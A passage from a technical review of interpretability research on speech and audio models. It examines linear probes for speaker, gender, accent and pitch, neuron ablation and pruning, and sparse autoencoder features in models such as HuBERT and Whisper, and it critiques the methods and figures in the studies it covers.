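which subtracts the part of *z* that lies along *v*. Take *z* = (5, 5), a speaker direction (0.6, 0.8) and, at right angles to it, a phone direction (0.8, −0.6). The frame measures 7 along the speaker direction and 1 along the phone direction. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which measures 0 along the speaker direction and still 1 along the phone direction.

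The researchers removed all 40 speaker directions in this way and trained linear probes to identify the speaker and the phone from single frames. They also ran an ABX test, which needs no probe. It checks whether one person's "aba" is closer to a second person's "aba" than to the second person's "apa". The table gives the error rates, in percent, before and after the removal.

| Model | Speaker probe | Phone probe | ABX test across speakers |
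|---|---|---|---|
| CPC, 512 dimensions | 0.45 → 82.30 | 25.18 → 25.37 | 4.11 → 3.77 |
| CPC, 256 dimensions | 10.21 → 84.69 | 36.47 → 37.20 | 8.10 → 6.73 |
| APC, 512 dimensions | 15.47 → 85.47 | 36.29 → 36.75 | 9.83 → 9.24 |

The speaker probes became wrong most of the time, while the phone probes barely changed. ABX errors fell, so differences between voices had been interfering with the comparison of sounds. Some speaker information survived, because the speaker probes still did better than guessing among 40 speakers, which would produce 97.5 percent errors. A nonlinear probe might recover more of it. Subtracting each speaker's average vector from that speaker's frames was enough to raise the larger CPC model's speaker error to 76.07 percent, so the probe had relied mostly on a constant offset for each voice.

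Liu and colleagues then computed speaker directions from 251 other readers and removed 57 of those directions from the frames of the original 40 readers. The speaker probe's error rate in the larger CPC model rose to 65.52 percent, so the directions partly generalize to new voices. Removing more than about 50 directions brought little further benefit, apparently because the weaker ones were specific to the 251 readers.

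In all these experiments, the researchers edited the vectors after the encoder had finished running. They showed that a simple operation can separate voice from phone, but the encoder may still use the voice while computing the vectors, for example to interpret vowels that men and women produce at different frequencies.

### Speaker information across layers

Mohamed and colleagues also trained speaker probes on single frames from every layer. In the later layers of wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec, a related encoder, these probes were less accurate than probes on untrained networks, where accuracy rose with depth. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that each layer mixes in more of the recording, so a late frame approaches an average over the whole utterance. Speaker-probe accuracy that rises with depth is therefore weak evidence that the model learned to represent voices during training.

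Huo and Dunbar included speaker identity when they compared HuBERT's training rounds, and they found a different result for wav2vec 2.0. Its scores followed the same pattern as first-round HuBERT's, with the most speaker information in the last layers. The results may disagree because Huo and Dunbar averaged the representations over each utterance before measuring them, which cancels much of the variation between phones and makes the voice easier to detect.

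In second-round HuBERT, the speaker score drops sharply in the last layers. Huo and Dunbar offer two reasons why HuBERT might discard speaker information. The acoustic measurements used to create its first training targets were designed to separate linguistic information from speaker information, and each training clip contains only one voice, so the model never compares speakers directly.

Absolute pitch, which helps identify a voice, is also harder to recover from the middle layers. Tanibata and colleagues could explain 89 percent of its variance from the lowest layers of the fully trained HuBERT, but only about 69 percent from layer 8. Relative pitch is easiest to read from the middle layers, so these layers apparently encode less about the frequency itself and more about whether a sound is high or low for that speaker.

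### Gender and recording quality in Whisper

Glazer and colleagues trained their gender probe and two others on every encoder layer of Whisper large-v3, after averaging each recording's frames into one vector. The results were as follows:

| Property | Training clips | Test clips | Accuracy at layer 0 | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's gender | 2,000 | 500 | 55.5% | 94.6% (layer 25) |
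| LibriSpeech "clean" or "other" | Development sets | Test sets | 58.4% | 90.0% (layer 27) |
| Accent, four groups | 2,400 | 337 | Not reported | 97.0% (layer 22) |

The low scores at layer 0 mean that a linear probe cannot reliably read gender or the LibriSpeech category from the encoder's averaged input. The improvement at later layers may not come from Whisper's training, because accuracy can also rise with depth in an untrained network, and Glazer and colleagues report no probe of an untrained Whisper. They also chose the best layer by its score on the test clips, which tends to inflate the result slightly.

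The gender probe had to generalize to new voices, since LibriSpeech, a corpus of English audiobook recordings, has different speakers in its training and test sets. But the test set has only 40 speakers. If each contributed equally to the 500 clips, consistently misclassifying one speaker would lower accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. The probe's 6.8-point lead over Qwen2-Audio's answers would then equal the effect of misclassifying fewer than three speakers.

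Glazer and colleagues describe the second probe as separating clean from noisy environments. Its labels are LibriSpeech's "clean" and "other" categories, which the corpus's creators did not define by noise. They transcribed the corpus with a recognizer trained on Wall Street Journal speech and ranked the speakers by word error rate (*Librispeech*, Panayotov, Chen and colleagues, 2015). The half with lower error rates became "clean" and the other half became "other". The "clean" half was meant to have, on average, higher recording quality and accents closer to US English, so a well-recorded speaker could easily end up in "other" because of their accent.

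The 90.0 percent accuracy therefore shows that Whisper's encoder contains information about how difficult a speaker was for an older recognizer. Background noise, accent, speaking rate and voice may all contribute to that difficulty. Researchers could test for noise alone by adding known amounts of it to copies of the same recordings, so that the two classes differ in no other way.

Glazer and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that Whisper's encoder captures noise. Gong, Khurana and colleagues argued in *Whisper-AT* (2023) that noise-robust recognizers "are also strong general audio event taggers". An audio event tagger labels sounds such as barking or music. If a tagger can work from a recognizer's vectors, those vectors can retain information about a barking dog even when the transcript omits it. Labels for specific sounds also suit tests for background noise better than LibriSpeech's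 categories, because they describe the background itself.

### Accents and shared speakers

The accent probe classified speech as New Zealand, Welsh Valleys, South African or Indian English, so random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 95.7 percent for Indian English to 99.2 percent for Welsh Valleys English.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, which lists overall accuracies of 79.0 percent at layer 20 and 82.5 percent at layer 25. Each layer only adds an update to the residual stream, so it would be surprising if accuracy rose to 97.0 percent at layer 22 and fell soon afterwards. The two sets of figures probably come from different tests, because the main result uses 337 clips, while the appendix's figures for individual accents are all multiples of 2 percent, as they would be with 50 clips per accent. About 80 percent is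 the safer estimate, and it is still far above chance.

A speaker normally has one accent, so if the same people appear in the training and test clips, an accent probe can recognize the voice and return the accent it learned for that person. Familiar voices can be very easy to recognize. Liu and colleagues' speaker probe had an error rate of 0.45 percent. Phone probes mostly avoid this problem because every speaker says nearly every phone, so recognizing a voice does not help to identify the phone. Mohamed and colleagues found that phone accuracy hardly depended on whether the test speakers had also appeared in training.

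Glazer and colleagues do not say whether any speakers appear in both the probe's training and test data. The clips come from *English_Accent_DataSet*, whose Hugging Face page lists about 50,400 training clips and 1,620 test clips but does not identify the speakers. The result could therefore reflect either a general representation of accents or a probe that had learned individual voices.

A control task, in which researchers train the same probe on randomly assigned labels, could distinguish these explanations. They would give each speaker one of the four accents at random and use it for all of that speaker's clips. These labels have nothing to do with pronunciation, so a score well above 25 percent would mean that the probe was recognizing speakers or their recording conditions. A simpler safeguard is to test only on new speakers, as Tanibata and colleagues did for pitch by reserving 6 of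 their 20 speakers for testing.

### Language, and whether models use what they keep

Whisper's decoder has to predict the language token from the encoder's output alone. If it does this more accurately than chance, that output must contain information about the language, and the decoder must use it. Once the token has been predicted, the decoder can also get the language from the token. Researchers could test which source affects the transcript more by supplying the wrong token and checking which language the transcript is in.

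The evidence from encoders trained without transcripts is weaker. Liu and colleagues cite 2022 work by de Seyssel and colleagues, in which vectors appear to cluster by language, gender or phone in two-dimensional plots. Recordings in different languages usually have different speakers, and often different equipment, so the language clusters may have several causes. Recording bilingual speakers in both languages would remove most of this ambiguity.

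Whisper has no output token for gender or accent. Its encoder may keep information about both because it helps with transcription, for example in recognizing a New Zealander's vowels, or merely because nothing in training penalizes keeping it. A probe would be equally accurate in either case.

To test whether a recognizer uses the accent directions in a middle layer, researchers could remove them, run the remaining layers and measure the word error rate on accented speech. As a control, they would remove the same number of random directions, chosen to change the vectors by a similar amount. If removing the accent directions raised the error rate clearly more, that would be evidence that the recognizer uses them. The researchers would still have to check that the removal had not also damaged phonetic information, since an accent consists largely of differences in how people pronounce phones.

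## Single neurons: what they respond to and what removing them does

Researchers can run the same kind of removal test on feedforward neurons. They usually first listen to the clips that activate a neuron most strongly to find out what it responds to. If all of these clips contain an *m* when the neuron's activation peaks, they label the neuron "m".

### Neurons that match speech sounds in Whisper

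In *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, Ellena Reid (writing as EllenaR, 2023) applied this method to the smallest Whisper model, using 10,000 two-second clips. The post lists the first 50 of the 1,536 neurons in the third of the encoder's four blocks, 40 of them with labels. Of these labels, 37 are speech sounds or short combinations of them, such as *m*, *th*, *st* or "eer", two are white noise and one is "microphone". Reid found nothing recognizable by ear in the first two blocks and guessed that their neurons respond to frequency patterns.

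The top clips show only a neuron's strongest activations. Two of the neurons each seemed to match a single phoneme on their top clips, but EllenaR heard other sounds at lower activations. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Top clips also don't show how often an *m* occurs without activating the "m" neuron, and the labels depend on which recordings are in the collection.

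*Feature Discovery in Audio Models*, which Sadov wrote in November 2024 for the Mozilla Builders programme, reproduced EllenaR's labels and examined the same neurons at other activation levels. At lower activations, the neuron for *j*, *ch* and *sh* also responds to *s*, *tr* and *dr*. Sadov points out that all of these sound somewhat like *j*, so a lower activation might just mean lower confidence that the sound is *j*.

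Sadov took the neurons' negative activations as further evidence that they don't represent phonemes linearly. The *m* neuron's most negative values also fall on *m* sounds, and the *j* neuron's positive peaks have negative values on both sides. But Whisper's activation function, GELU, could produce both patterns. Its output is almost zero for very negative inputs, dips to about −0.17 when the input is near −0.75, and then rises. If a neuron's input climbs from far below zero to a high value during a sound and then falls back, its output passes through the dip twice. Sadov found values between −0.17 and −0.15 beside the peaks, at the bottom of the dip.

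Sadov's doubts led to work on sparse dictionaries, which look for directions in the residual stream instead of single neurons.

### Local attention and a decoder that predicts text

EllenaR also tested how far the encoder's attention needs to reach by letting each frame attend only to the *k* nearest frames on either side. With *k* = 100, or two seconds each way, Whisper still transcribed most of a clip from an interview show, but "while feeding even hotter wings" became "what feeding, eating hot wings". With *k* = 75, it also lost the opening words. With *k* = 20, only "I'm joined today" remained, and with *k* = 10, the transcript was empty.

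EllenaR concludes that the encoder represents information locally. However, even with *k* = 75, information can move 75 frames in each of the four blocks, or six seconds in total. EllenaR later commented that about four of the six heads in each layer work normally with *k* = 10, and that the other one or two cause the damage.

In another experiment, EllenaR replaced some of the encoder's output frames with frames from a padded, silent input. Replacing the first second removed the words "hot ones" and left the rest of the transcript intact. Replacing half a second in the middle removed "answer hot questions". For this clip at least, the decoder seems to get each word from a small group of frames. This may not hold for larger Whisper models, which tolerate dropped frames much better.

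EllenaR's third claim is that the decoder acts as a weak language model, even though it never trained on text alone. Three observations support this:

- When the encoder received only padding and EllenaR supplied the first word of the transcript, the decoder's most likely next words followed common English word pairs.
- Words with related meanings have similar vectors in the decoder's vocabulary. So do words that sound alike, such as "rug", "mug" and "tug", which a language model trained on text would have little reason to group.
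- Some neurons in the decoder's first block respond to topics. The top clips for one include "cheese", "this salad" and "dinner", while another responds to numbers and a third to verbs for moving things.

The padding experiment is the most direct evidence because it removes the sound. But it gives the decoder only one word of context, and it doesn't measure how strongly the decoder's predictions from context influence its output when the speech is clear.

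### Selecting neurons for phones, gender and pitch

Listening to clips is slow and subjective. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) replaced it with a counting rule in *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, working mainly with MelHuBERT, a version of HuBERT that takes a mel spectrogram as input.

For each frame, they count a neuron as active if the absolute value of its activation is in the layer's top 1 percent, or about 31 of 3,072 neurons. They then calculate how often each neuron is active during each phone, and link the neuron to the phone if that rate exceeds 1 percent, the rate expected by chance.

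Next they divide the data into groups. For gender, the groups are male and female speakers. For pitch, they are three ranges with boundaries at about 129 and 180 hertz. For phones, they are vowels, voiced consonants and unvoiced consonants. Let *N*ᵢ be the set of neurons linked to at least 80 percent of the phones in group *i*. The group's own neurons are those that belong to no other group's set:

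*G*ᵢ = *N*ᵢ \ ⋃ *N*ⱼ (over all *j* ≠ *i*).

The property neurons are all the group neurons together, *P* = ⋃ *G*ᵢ.

Suppose a neuron is linked to 35 of 39 phones when women say them and to 20 when men do. It passes the 80 percent threshold (31.2 phones) only for women, so it is labeled a female neuron. A neuron linked to 32 phones for women and 31 for men would get the same label, so the label doesn't guarantee a large difference between the groups.

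The first and last layers have more gender and pitch neurons than the middle layers, which matches the probe results for absolute pitch. Many neurons are in both groups, as expected, since men's voices are lower on average.

### Removing and protecting property neurons

Lin and colleagues tested the gender neurons in a copy of MelHuBERT that they had trained to identify speakers. They set the output directions of one gender's neurons to zero. The table shows how many percentage points the identification error rate rose.

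| Neurons removed | Male speakers | Female speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 22.43 | 2.24 |
| Female | 4.10 | 18.58 |

The targeted group was affected about ten times as much as the other group in one case and 4.5 times as much in the second, whereas general damage to the model would have affected both groups about equally. The model evidently uses these neurons to tell speakers of that gender apart, which neither a probe nor a list of top clips could establish.

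Lin and colleagues also used property neurons to guide pruning, which shrinks a model by deleting neurons. A common method deletes the neurons with the smallest L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. They instead kept the neurons for phones, gender and pitch and deleted the rest, about 80 percent of the total. After further training, this model recognized phones, identified speakers and reconstructed pitch better than the one pruned by norm. Protecting property neurons also helped when they pruned models already trained for one task, until about 5 percent of all neurons remained. For these models, they kept phone neurons for phone recognition and gender neurons for speaker identification.

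These results are weaker evidence about what the neurons represent. The L1 norm depends only on weights, whereas the property method selects neurons that were highly active on real speech. Any method based on activity might have outperformed the L1 norm, whatever property it targeted. The remaining neurons could also have taken on new roles during the further training.

### Speaker neurons without speaker labels

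The counting rule works poorly for individual speakers. A neuron must belong to only one group to qualify, so fewer qualify as the number of groups grows. Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, therefore replaced speaker labels with a few unsupervised clusters.

The researchers sorted MelHuBERT's ninth-layer frames into three sound clusters, which roughly separated vowels from consonants. They also sorted recordings into two voice clusters by i-vector, a compact description of a recording's voice computed without speaker labels. One voice cluster was 97.23 percent male and the other 89.82 percent female, so the method mostly distinguishes gender, not individuals. A neuron counts as a voice neuron if it is active above the chance rate in all three sound clusters for one voice cluster but not for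 the other.

The researchers then pruned MelHuBERT in one step to an average of 867 neurons per layer and tested it on four tasks. Phone recognition is measured by error rate, so lower is better, and the other tasks are measured by accuracy. All scores are percentages.

| Task | Unpruned | Norm-based pruning | Cluster neurons protected | 2024 property neurons protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker identification | 63.96 | 54.08 | 62.96 | 58.27 |
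| Phone recognition (error) | 8.17 | 9.11 | 9.11 | 9.00 |
| Emotion recognition | 57.52 | 55.92 | 58.67 | 54.82 |
| Intent classification | 72.24 | 67.65 | 82.64 | 68.78 |

Protecting the cluster neurons preserved nearly all speaker accuracy. Protection helped much less when the researchers pruned gradually and trained the model between steps. Speaker accuracy was then 52.66 percent with protection and 51.04 percent without it.

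The benefit extended beyond speaker tasks. Intent classification, which depends on the words of a command, improved most and exceeded the score of the unpruned model, which Lin and colleagues suspect had slightly overfitted. In gradual pruning, speaker accuracy fell by 3.82 points when the sound-cluster neurons were left unprotected and by 2.80 points when the voice neurons were. Lin and colleagues note earlier findings that phonetic information helps models learn to represent speakers. The experiment shows that the protected neurons are useful, but gives little reason to call them speaker neurons.

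### Automatic descriptions of neurons

*AND* (Wu, Lin and Weng, 2024) automated the listening step. In its method, Audio Network Dissection, one model captions every clip in a collection. A language model then summarizes what the captions of a neuron's highest-activation clips have in common, and does the same for its lowest-activation clips. The method deletes any statement from the first summary that closely resembles one in the second, because a trait found in both, such as clear sound, probably describes the collection and not the neuron.

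Wu and colleagues tested the method on models that classify 50 kinds of everyday sound. Each neuron in the output layer stands for a known class, so they could check the names the method gave. A version that chose from a fixed list of concepts named all 50 neurons correctly in AST, a model trained entirely with labels. It named 58 percent correctly in BEATs, a self-supervised model in which they had trained only the final layer on these classes.

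Summaries of middle-layer neurons have no correct answer to check against, so the researchers rated the summaries for 120 neurons themselves, after a trial with online workers went badly. They judged each summary by five of the neuron's top clips and gave an average score of 3.49 out of 5. The method can also miss the responses at mid-range activations that EllenaR heard, because it compares only a neuron's highest and lowest activations.

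Removing neurons was a harder test of the descriptions. For each sound class, Wu and colleagues deleted the neurons whose description mentioned it, 2,808 on average in AST. The model's confidence score fell by 10.73 on the target class and 6.83 on the others. Deleting 3,000 random neurons lowered confidence more, but almost equally, by 13.52 on the target class and 13.48 on the others. The descriptions therefore identified some neurons specific to a class, along with many that were not. When neurons were instead selected with the fixed list that had done perfectly on the output layer, confidence fell slightly less on the target class (7.18) than on the others (7.41). In BEATs without full retraining, even selecting neurons by their descriptions produced a difference of only 0.10 between the target class and the others.

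### Labels that change with the data

A neuron's label can also depend on the recordings used to find it. In *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026) searched four models for neurons that respond to particular emotions. The sets they found separately in each language barely overlapped. Among the most emotion-selective neurons, an effect common to all the languages accounted for 30 to 59 percent of the emotion-related variation in activity, depending on the model. The recordings for each language came from a single collection, so some of the remaining variation may reflect actors or recording conditions rather than language.

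*Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control in Multilingual Speech–Text Models* (Nakai, Suresh and Demberg, 2026) selected, for each of five languages, the 1,000 neurons that best identified the language in spoken input and the 1,000 that best identified it in written input. In the translation model SeamlessM4T, the two sets shared 5 to 7 percent of their neurons, less than the 14 to 15 percent shared by random selections. In Qwen2-Audio, they shared 45 to 47 percent. Whether a neuron that identifies spoken German also responds to written German may therefore depend on the model.

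### Whether removal damages only the target

Comparing selected neurons with random ones shows whether the selected neurons matter more, but not what they matter for. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) removed 26 neurons that responded to both classical music and jazz from a self-supervised audio model. This mainly improved the model's recognition of country and pop, while removing 26 random neurons changed nothing. In a second test, removing 22 neurons that responded to both anger and happiness reduced accuracy on those two emotions and changed accuracy on the others only slightly.

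Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, measured specificity most directly. They set 0.5 percent of the language model's feedforward neurons to zero and compared accuracy on the target emotion with accuracy on the others. One method selected the neurons most often active for an emotion. Another, based on contrast, selected those whose activity for that emotion most exceeded their activity for the next-highest emotion. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over three datasets.

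| Model | Random neurons | Frequency: target, others | Contrast: target, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | +0.32 | −7.62, −7.33 | −13.50, +1.75 |
| Kimi-Audio | −0.51 | +0.27, −0.55 | −11.65, +0.44 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −0.13 | −34.62, −35.30 | −14.63, +0.70 |

In Audio Flamingo 3, removing the neurons chosen by the frequency method did far more damage than random removal, but it hurt performance on every emotion equally, probably because the method selected neurons that are active for almost any input. If the researchers had tested only the target emotion, the method might have looked successful. The contrast method mainly affected the target emotion in all three models. Removing more neurons increased the damage to the target but also spread it to other emotions.

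The contrast result doesn't establish whether removing the neurons weakens the model's perception of anger or only its tendency to answer "angry", because the neurons are in the language model, which has to choose the name of an emotion from a list. A weaker tendency to answer "angry" would also explain why accuracy on the other emotions rose slightly, since the model would mislabel fewer of those recordings as angry. Zhao and colleagues shuffled the order of the options, which rules out a preference for a position in the list but not a preference for a particular word.

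## Sparse dictionary features in audio encoders

Superposition, in which a model represents properties as overlapping directions, would explain why some neurons respond to several unrelated sounds. Researchers look for these directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on activations from the speech model. The SAE rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list, or dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and its coefficient in the sum for a frame is the feature's activation on that frame.

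### The equations and a small example

An SAE has its own encoder and decoder, separate from those of the speech model. For a frame's vector *x*, they compute

*f* = σ(*Ex* + *b*) and *x̂* = *Df* + *c*.

The list *f* contains one activation per feature, and each column of the matrix *D* is one feature's direction. The reconstruction *x̂* is the sum of a constant vector *c* and the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activation. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to minimize the squared error ‖*x* − *x̂*‖².

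A dictionary usually has several times as many features as *x* has numbers, so many different sums of features can produce the same vector. The function σ narrows the choice by setting all but a few activations to zero. Suppose each frame has only two numbers and the dictionary has three directions of length one: (1, 0) for *m*, (0, 1) for a barking dog and (0.6, 0.8) for *s*. For the frame (3, 4), the encoder computes 3 for *m*, 4 for barking and 5 for *s*. Adding all three features in these amounts would give (6, 8), which is twice the original vector. Keeping only the largest gives 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which reconstructs the frame perfectly from a single feature.

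However, a frame containing *m* with strength 3 and barking with strength 4 has the same vector, and the SAE would encode it as *s*. The method assumes that the description with the fewest features is correct, and a good reconstruction does not test that assumption.

Researchers can enforce sparsity by adding an L1 penalty, λΣ|*f*ⱼ|, to the error. The penalty pushes unneeded activations to zero but also shrinks the useful ones. In the example, it would lower the activation of *s* from 5 to 5 − λ/2. A TopK SAE avoids this shrinkage by keeping the *k* largest activations on each frame and setting the rest to zero. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the *k* × *n* largest activations in a batch of *n* frames, so each frame keeps *k* on average. The table shows three frames, four features and *k* = 2.

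| Frame | Activations | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.2, 0.1 | None |
| A vowel | 3, 2, 0.3, 0 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Speech over music | 4, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 | 4, 3.5 | All four |

BatchTopK gives more features to complicated frames and none to empty ones. As a side effect, a feature's activation on one frame can depend on the other frames in the batch. For example, if the speech-over-music frame were missing from the table, the silent frame would keep one of its two weak activations instead of losing both.

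### What the features of Whisper and HuBERT respond to

Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, trained BatchTopK SAEs on every encoder layer of Whisper small and HuBERT base. Both encoders have 12 layers, each of which outputs 768 numbers per frame. Each dictionary has eight times as many features (6,144), and an average of 50 are active on a frame. Training used just under 2,800 hours of audio per dictionary. About 40 percent of the frames came from speech, 45 percent from music and 15 percent from other sounds.

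Aparin and colleagues tested whether a dictionary preserves the information Whisper needs by replacing one layer's activations with their reconstructions during a run. The word error rate on clean audiobook recordings rose only from 5.1 to 5.2 percent. The replacement had a larger effect on WHAM, a collection of background noise. The share of those clips with a no-speech probability below 0.5 fell from 51 to 36 percent, which the researchers could not explain.

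They then used four methods to work out what individual features respond to:

| Sound | Where they found a feature | How they identified it |
|---|---|---|
| Whispering | HuBERT, layers 1–5 | Labelled clips |
| Laughter | HuBERT, layers 1–6; Whisper, layers 1, 6 and 9 | Labelled clips |
| Sighs, sneezes | Both models, within layers 1–7 | Labelled clips |
| Start and end of speech | Several layers of both models | Averaged spectrograms |
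| Alarms, beeps, birdsong, guitar | Layers not specified | Automatic captions |
| Phonemes | Both models, layer 12 | Aligned transcripts |

For the labelled clips, the researchers tried a series of activation thresholds for each feature and measured how well each threshold separated clips with the label from all others. A feature qualified if its F1 score exceeded 0.5 at any threshold. This is a low bar, since a feature that misses half of the laughter and is wrong half of the time when it is active scores exactly 0.5. The best feature for whispering reached 0.6. Searching thousands of features at many thresholds also makes chance matches more likely, and Aparin and colleagues don't describe checking the selected features on separate clips.

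No single feature reliably identified animal sounds or breathing. Aparin and colleagues suggest that the encoders spread these concepts over several features. "Animal sounds" is also a much broader label than "laughter", since barks and birdsong have little in common acoustically. The captions did reveal a feature for a narrower category, birds chirping.

The researchers found the speech-boundary features differently. They took features that were much more active on speech than on music or other sounds, cut out one second of spectrogram around each active frame, and averaged the pieces. For feature 3249 in HuBERT's layer 11, the sound energy lies mostly after the active frame, so the feature marks the start of speech. For feature 3081, the energy lies mostly before the active frame, so it marks the end.

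Each feature's active frames were joined into two-second chunks. One model captioned each chunk, and GPT-4o mini summarized the captions into a description of the feature. This worked for alarms and guitars, but a feature for the syllable "ba" was described as "a man is speaking". The captioning model was trained mainly on music and everyday sounds, and a string of isolated syllables from different speakers resembles a crowd talking. *AR&D* (2026), which applies a TopK SAE inside an audio-language model, instead captions the clips that best represent a feature.

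Aparin and colleagues also counted how many features favor one type of audio. They classed a feature as musical if it was active at least once in a much larger share of music clips than of speech or sound clips. Roughly 20 to 28 percent of Whisper's detected features were specific to music, while speech-specific features peaked at about 13 percent. Nearly half of the SAE's training frames were music, and an SAE's error falls most when its features represent whatever is common in its training data, so these percentages don't show that Whisper devotes more of its encoder to music than to speech.

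### The phoneme accuracies of 0.92 and 0.89

*AudioSAE* reports its most impressive results on phonemes. Aparin and colleagues used alignment software to find which phoneme a reader was saying in each frame of 1,000 clips. They labeled a feature with a phoneme if that phoneme accounted for more than half of the frames in which the feature was active. On a test set of 1,000 clips, these labels had an accuracy of 0.92 for Whisper's last layer and 0.89 for HuBERT's.

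However, the scoring rule is unusually generous. A frame counts as correct if at least one active feature has the right label, even if other active features are labelled for different phonemes. Suppose three labelled features are active on a frame, each is right 55 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.45³, or 91 percent. Features that are individually right only slightly more than half the time could therefore produce a score like Whisper's.

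Even random labels can score well under this rule if enough features are active. With 39 equally common phonemes, ten randomly labelled features would include the right phoneme on 23 percent of frames, and fifty would include it on 73 percent. Aparin and colleagues do not report how many labelled features are typically active or what score shuffled labels would get, so it is hard to judge how much of the 0.92 comes from the rule.

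The result shows that a feature associated with the correct phoneme is active on most frames, but not that a reader of the features could tell which of several active labels is correct. A stricter test would allow one answer per frame, such as the label of the strongest feature. Phone probes already give only one answer per frame, so their accuracies are not comparable with these.

### Dictionaries for other models

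In *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Parra (2025) trained an SAE with an L1 penalty on activations from the final feedforward layer of a large HuBERT model. The activations came from 762,438 frames of TIMIT, a speech corpus with detailed phonetic labels. The dictionary had 4,096 features, of which about 3 percent were active at a time.

Parra ranked the features by how much their activation varied and examined the top ones. Four of them, including features 3233 and 385, responded most to affricates, the class of sounds that includes *ch* and *j*. Others, including features 1627, 3320 and 170, were active on every class of sound. Sparsity alone evidently did not give each feature a single meaning. This HuBERT had also been trained further on transcribed speech, so its phonetic features may come partly from the transcripts.

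A sparse dictionary can describe a whole utterance, not just a single frame. Pluth, Zhou and Gurbani (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Insights on Voice Embeddings*, studied Titanet, a speaker-recognition network that turns a recording of any length into a vector of 192 numbers. They trained TopK SAEs on about 1.1 million of these vectors from customer-support calls. When they listened to clips that activated the same feature, few features matched anything obvious in the audio, so they labelled a set of clips by hand and used a simple classifier to find the feature that best predicted each label.

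In a dictionary of 200 features, with 20 active at a time, one feature identified Spanish speech with 99.2 percent precision and 95.5 percent recall, and another identified hold music with 92.3 percent precision and 99.1 percent recall. Many of the English clips that activated the Spanish feature seemed to come from native Spanish speakers, so that feature may partly represent an accent.

Larger dictionaries had no general Spanish feature. With 300 features, one responded to Spanish-speaking women and another to Spanish-speaking men, an effect researchers call feature splitting. The recall of the best single feature settled at around 70 percent, close to the share of Spanish test clips recorded by women (279 of 400). Because of feature splitting, the number and breadth of concepts in a dictionary depend partly on the size researchers choose.

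None of the dictionaries had a feature for English. Most of the calls were in English, and Pluth and colleagues suggest that English is the SAE's default and that features mark only departures from it. They did not search for a gender feature because they found perceived gender hard to label consistently. However, the split in the Spanish feature shows that the vectors contain some information about perceived gender.

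It was unclear how a dictionary would represent properties that vary continuously, such as pitch or speaking rate. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fits linear maps from the features to pitch, amplitude and timbre instead of looking for one feature per property, so many features can contribute to a single estimate.

Pluth and colleagues tested the Spanish feature by changing its activation and decoding the result. Reconstructions of English clips moved towards the average Spanish vector, and those of Spanish clips towards the average English one. This confirms that the feature's direction points from English towards Spanish, but they did not test whether Titanet's speaker recognition depends on the feature.

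### Smaller experiments on Whisper

Sadov built several dictionaries for Whisper's residual stream, where individual coordinates are not expected to correspond to sounds. A 200-feature dictionary for the smallest Whisper model mixed similar phonemes, such as *ch* and *sh*. Turning down its feature for *th* removed several *th* sounds from a transcript. A much larger TopK dictionary separated *w*, *m* and *r*, but many of its features were dead, meaning they never activated.

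In Whisper large-v3, Sadov found features for phonemes, for the words "you" and "I", and for the start of speech after a silence. One feature was active in pauses where a writer would put a comma. Multiplying its activation by 100 filled a transcript with commas. The test used only one recording and an extreme change, but it intervened on Whisper itself. It suggests that the decoder can use the length or melody of a pause to choose punctuation, even though the words themselves don't mark the pause.

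A dictionary that Sadov trained on everyday sounds had features for laughter and for keyboard clacking. Other features grouped sounds that are acoustically similar but come from different sources. One responded to sirens, animal cries and crying infants, and another to bells, buzzing and honking. Someone who labels sounds by their source might consider these features polysemantic, but "a loud, wavering, high-pitched sound" would describe the siren feature well.

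An informal study of the smallest Whisper model failed to isolate gender. A classifier using the top features from the last encoder layer recognized almost none of the female speakers. But the dictionary was barely sparse, with about half of its features active at a time. Linear probes also find gender easily in the encoder of Whisper large-v3. The failure may therefore come from the dictionary or the classifier rather than the speech model.

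### Whether the same features recur

SAE training starts from random numbers, so a feature could be an accident of one run. Aparin and colleagues trained a second set of dictionaries on HuBERT with a different random seed and compared the two sets. For features *a* and *b*, they divided the number of frames on which both are active by the number on which at least one is:

IoU(*a*, *b*) = |*a* ∩ *b*| / |*a* ∪ *b*|.

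A feature counted as recurring if its intersection over union (IoU) with some feature in the other dictionary exceeded 0.5. Two features that are each active on 100 frames match if they share 70 of those frames (IoU = 70/130, or 0.54), but not if they share 60 (IoU = 60/140, or 0.43).

The table converts the reported counts into percentages of all 6,144 features. The last column compares HuBERT's features with those in the same layer of Whisper.

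| Layer | HuBERT, two seeds: speech | Everyday sounds | Music | HuBERT and Whisper: speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 5.9 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 28.8 | 22.7 | 24.7 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 47.7 | 37.3 | 41.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 69.9 | 44.4 | 55.2 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 51.5 | 29.7 | 36.9 | 2.9 |

*AudioSAE* summarizes this as over 50 percent of features remaining consistent. In the table, that is true only of layers 10 and 12 on speech and layer 10 on music, and no layer exceeds 50 percent on everyday sounds. Dead features lower all the percentages, because a feature that never activates cannot match anything. For Whisper, the researchers compared the finished dictionaries only with copies saved halfway through the same training run, which does not test the effect of the random seed.

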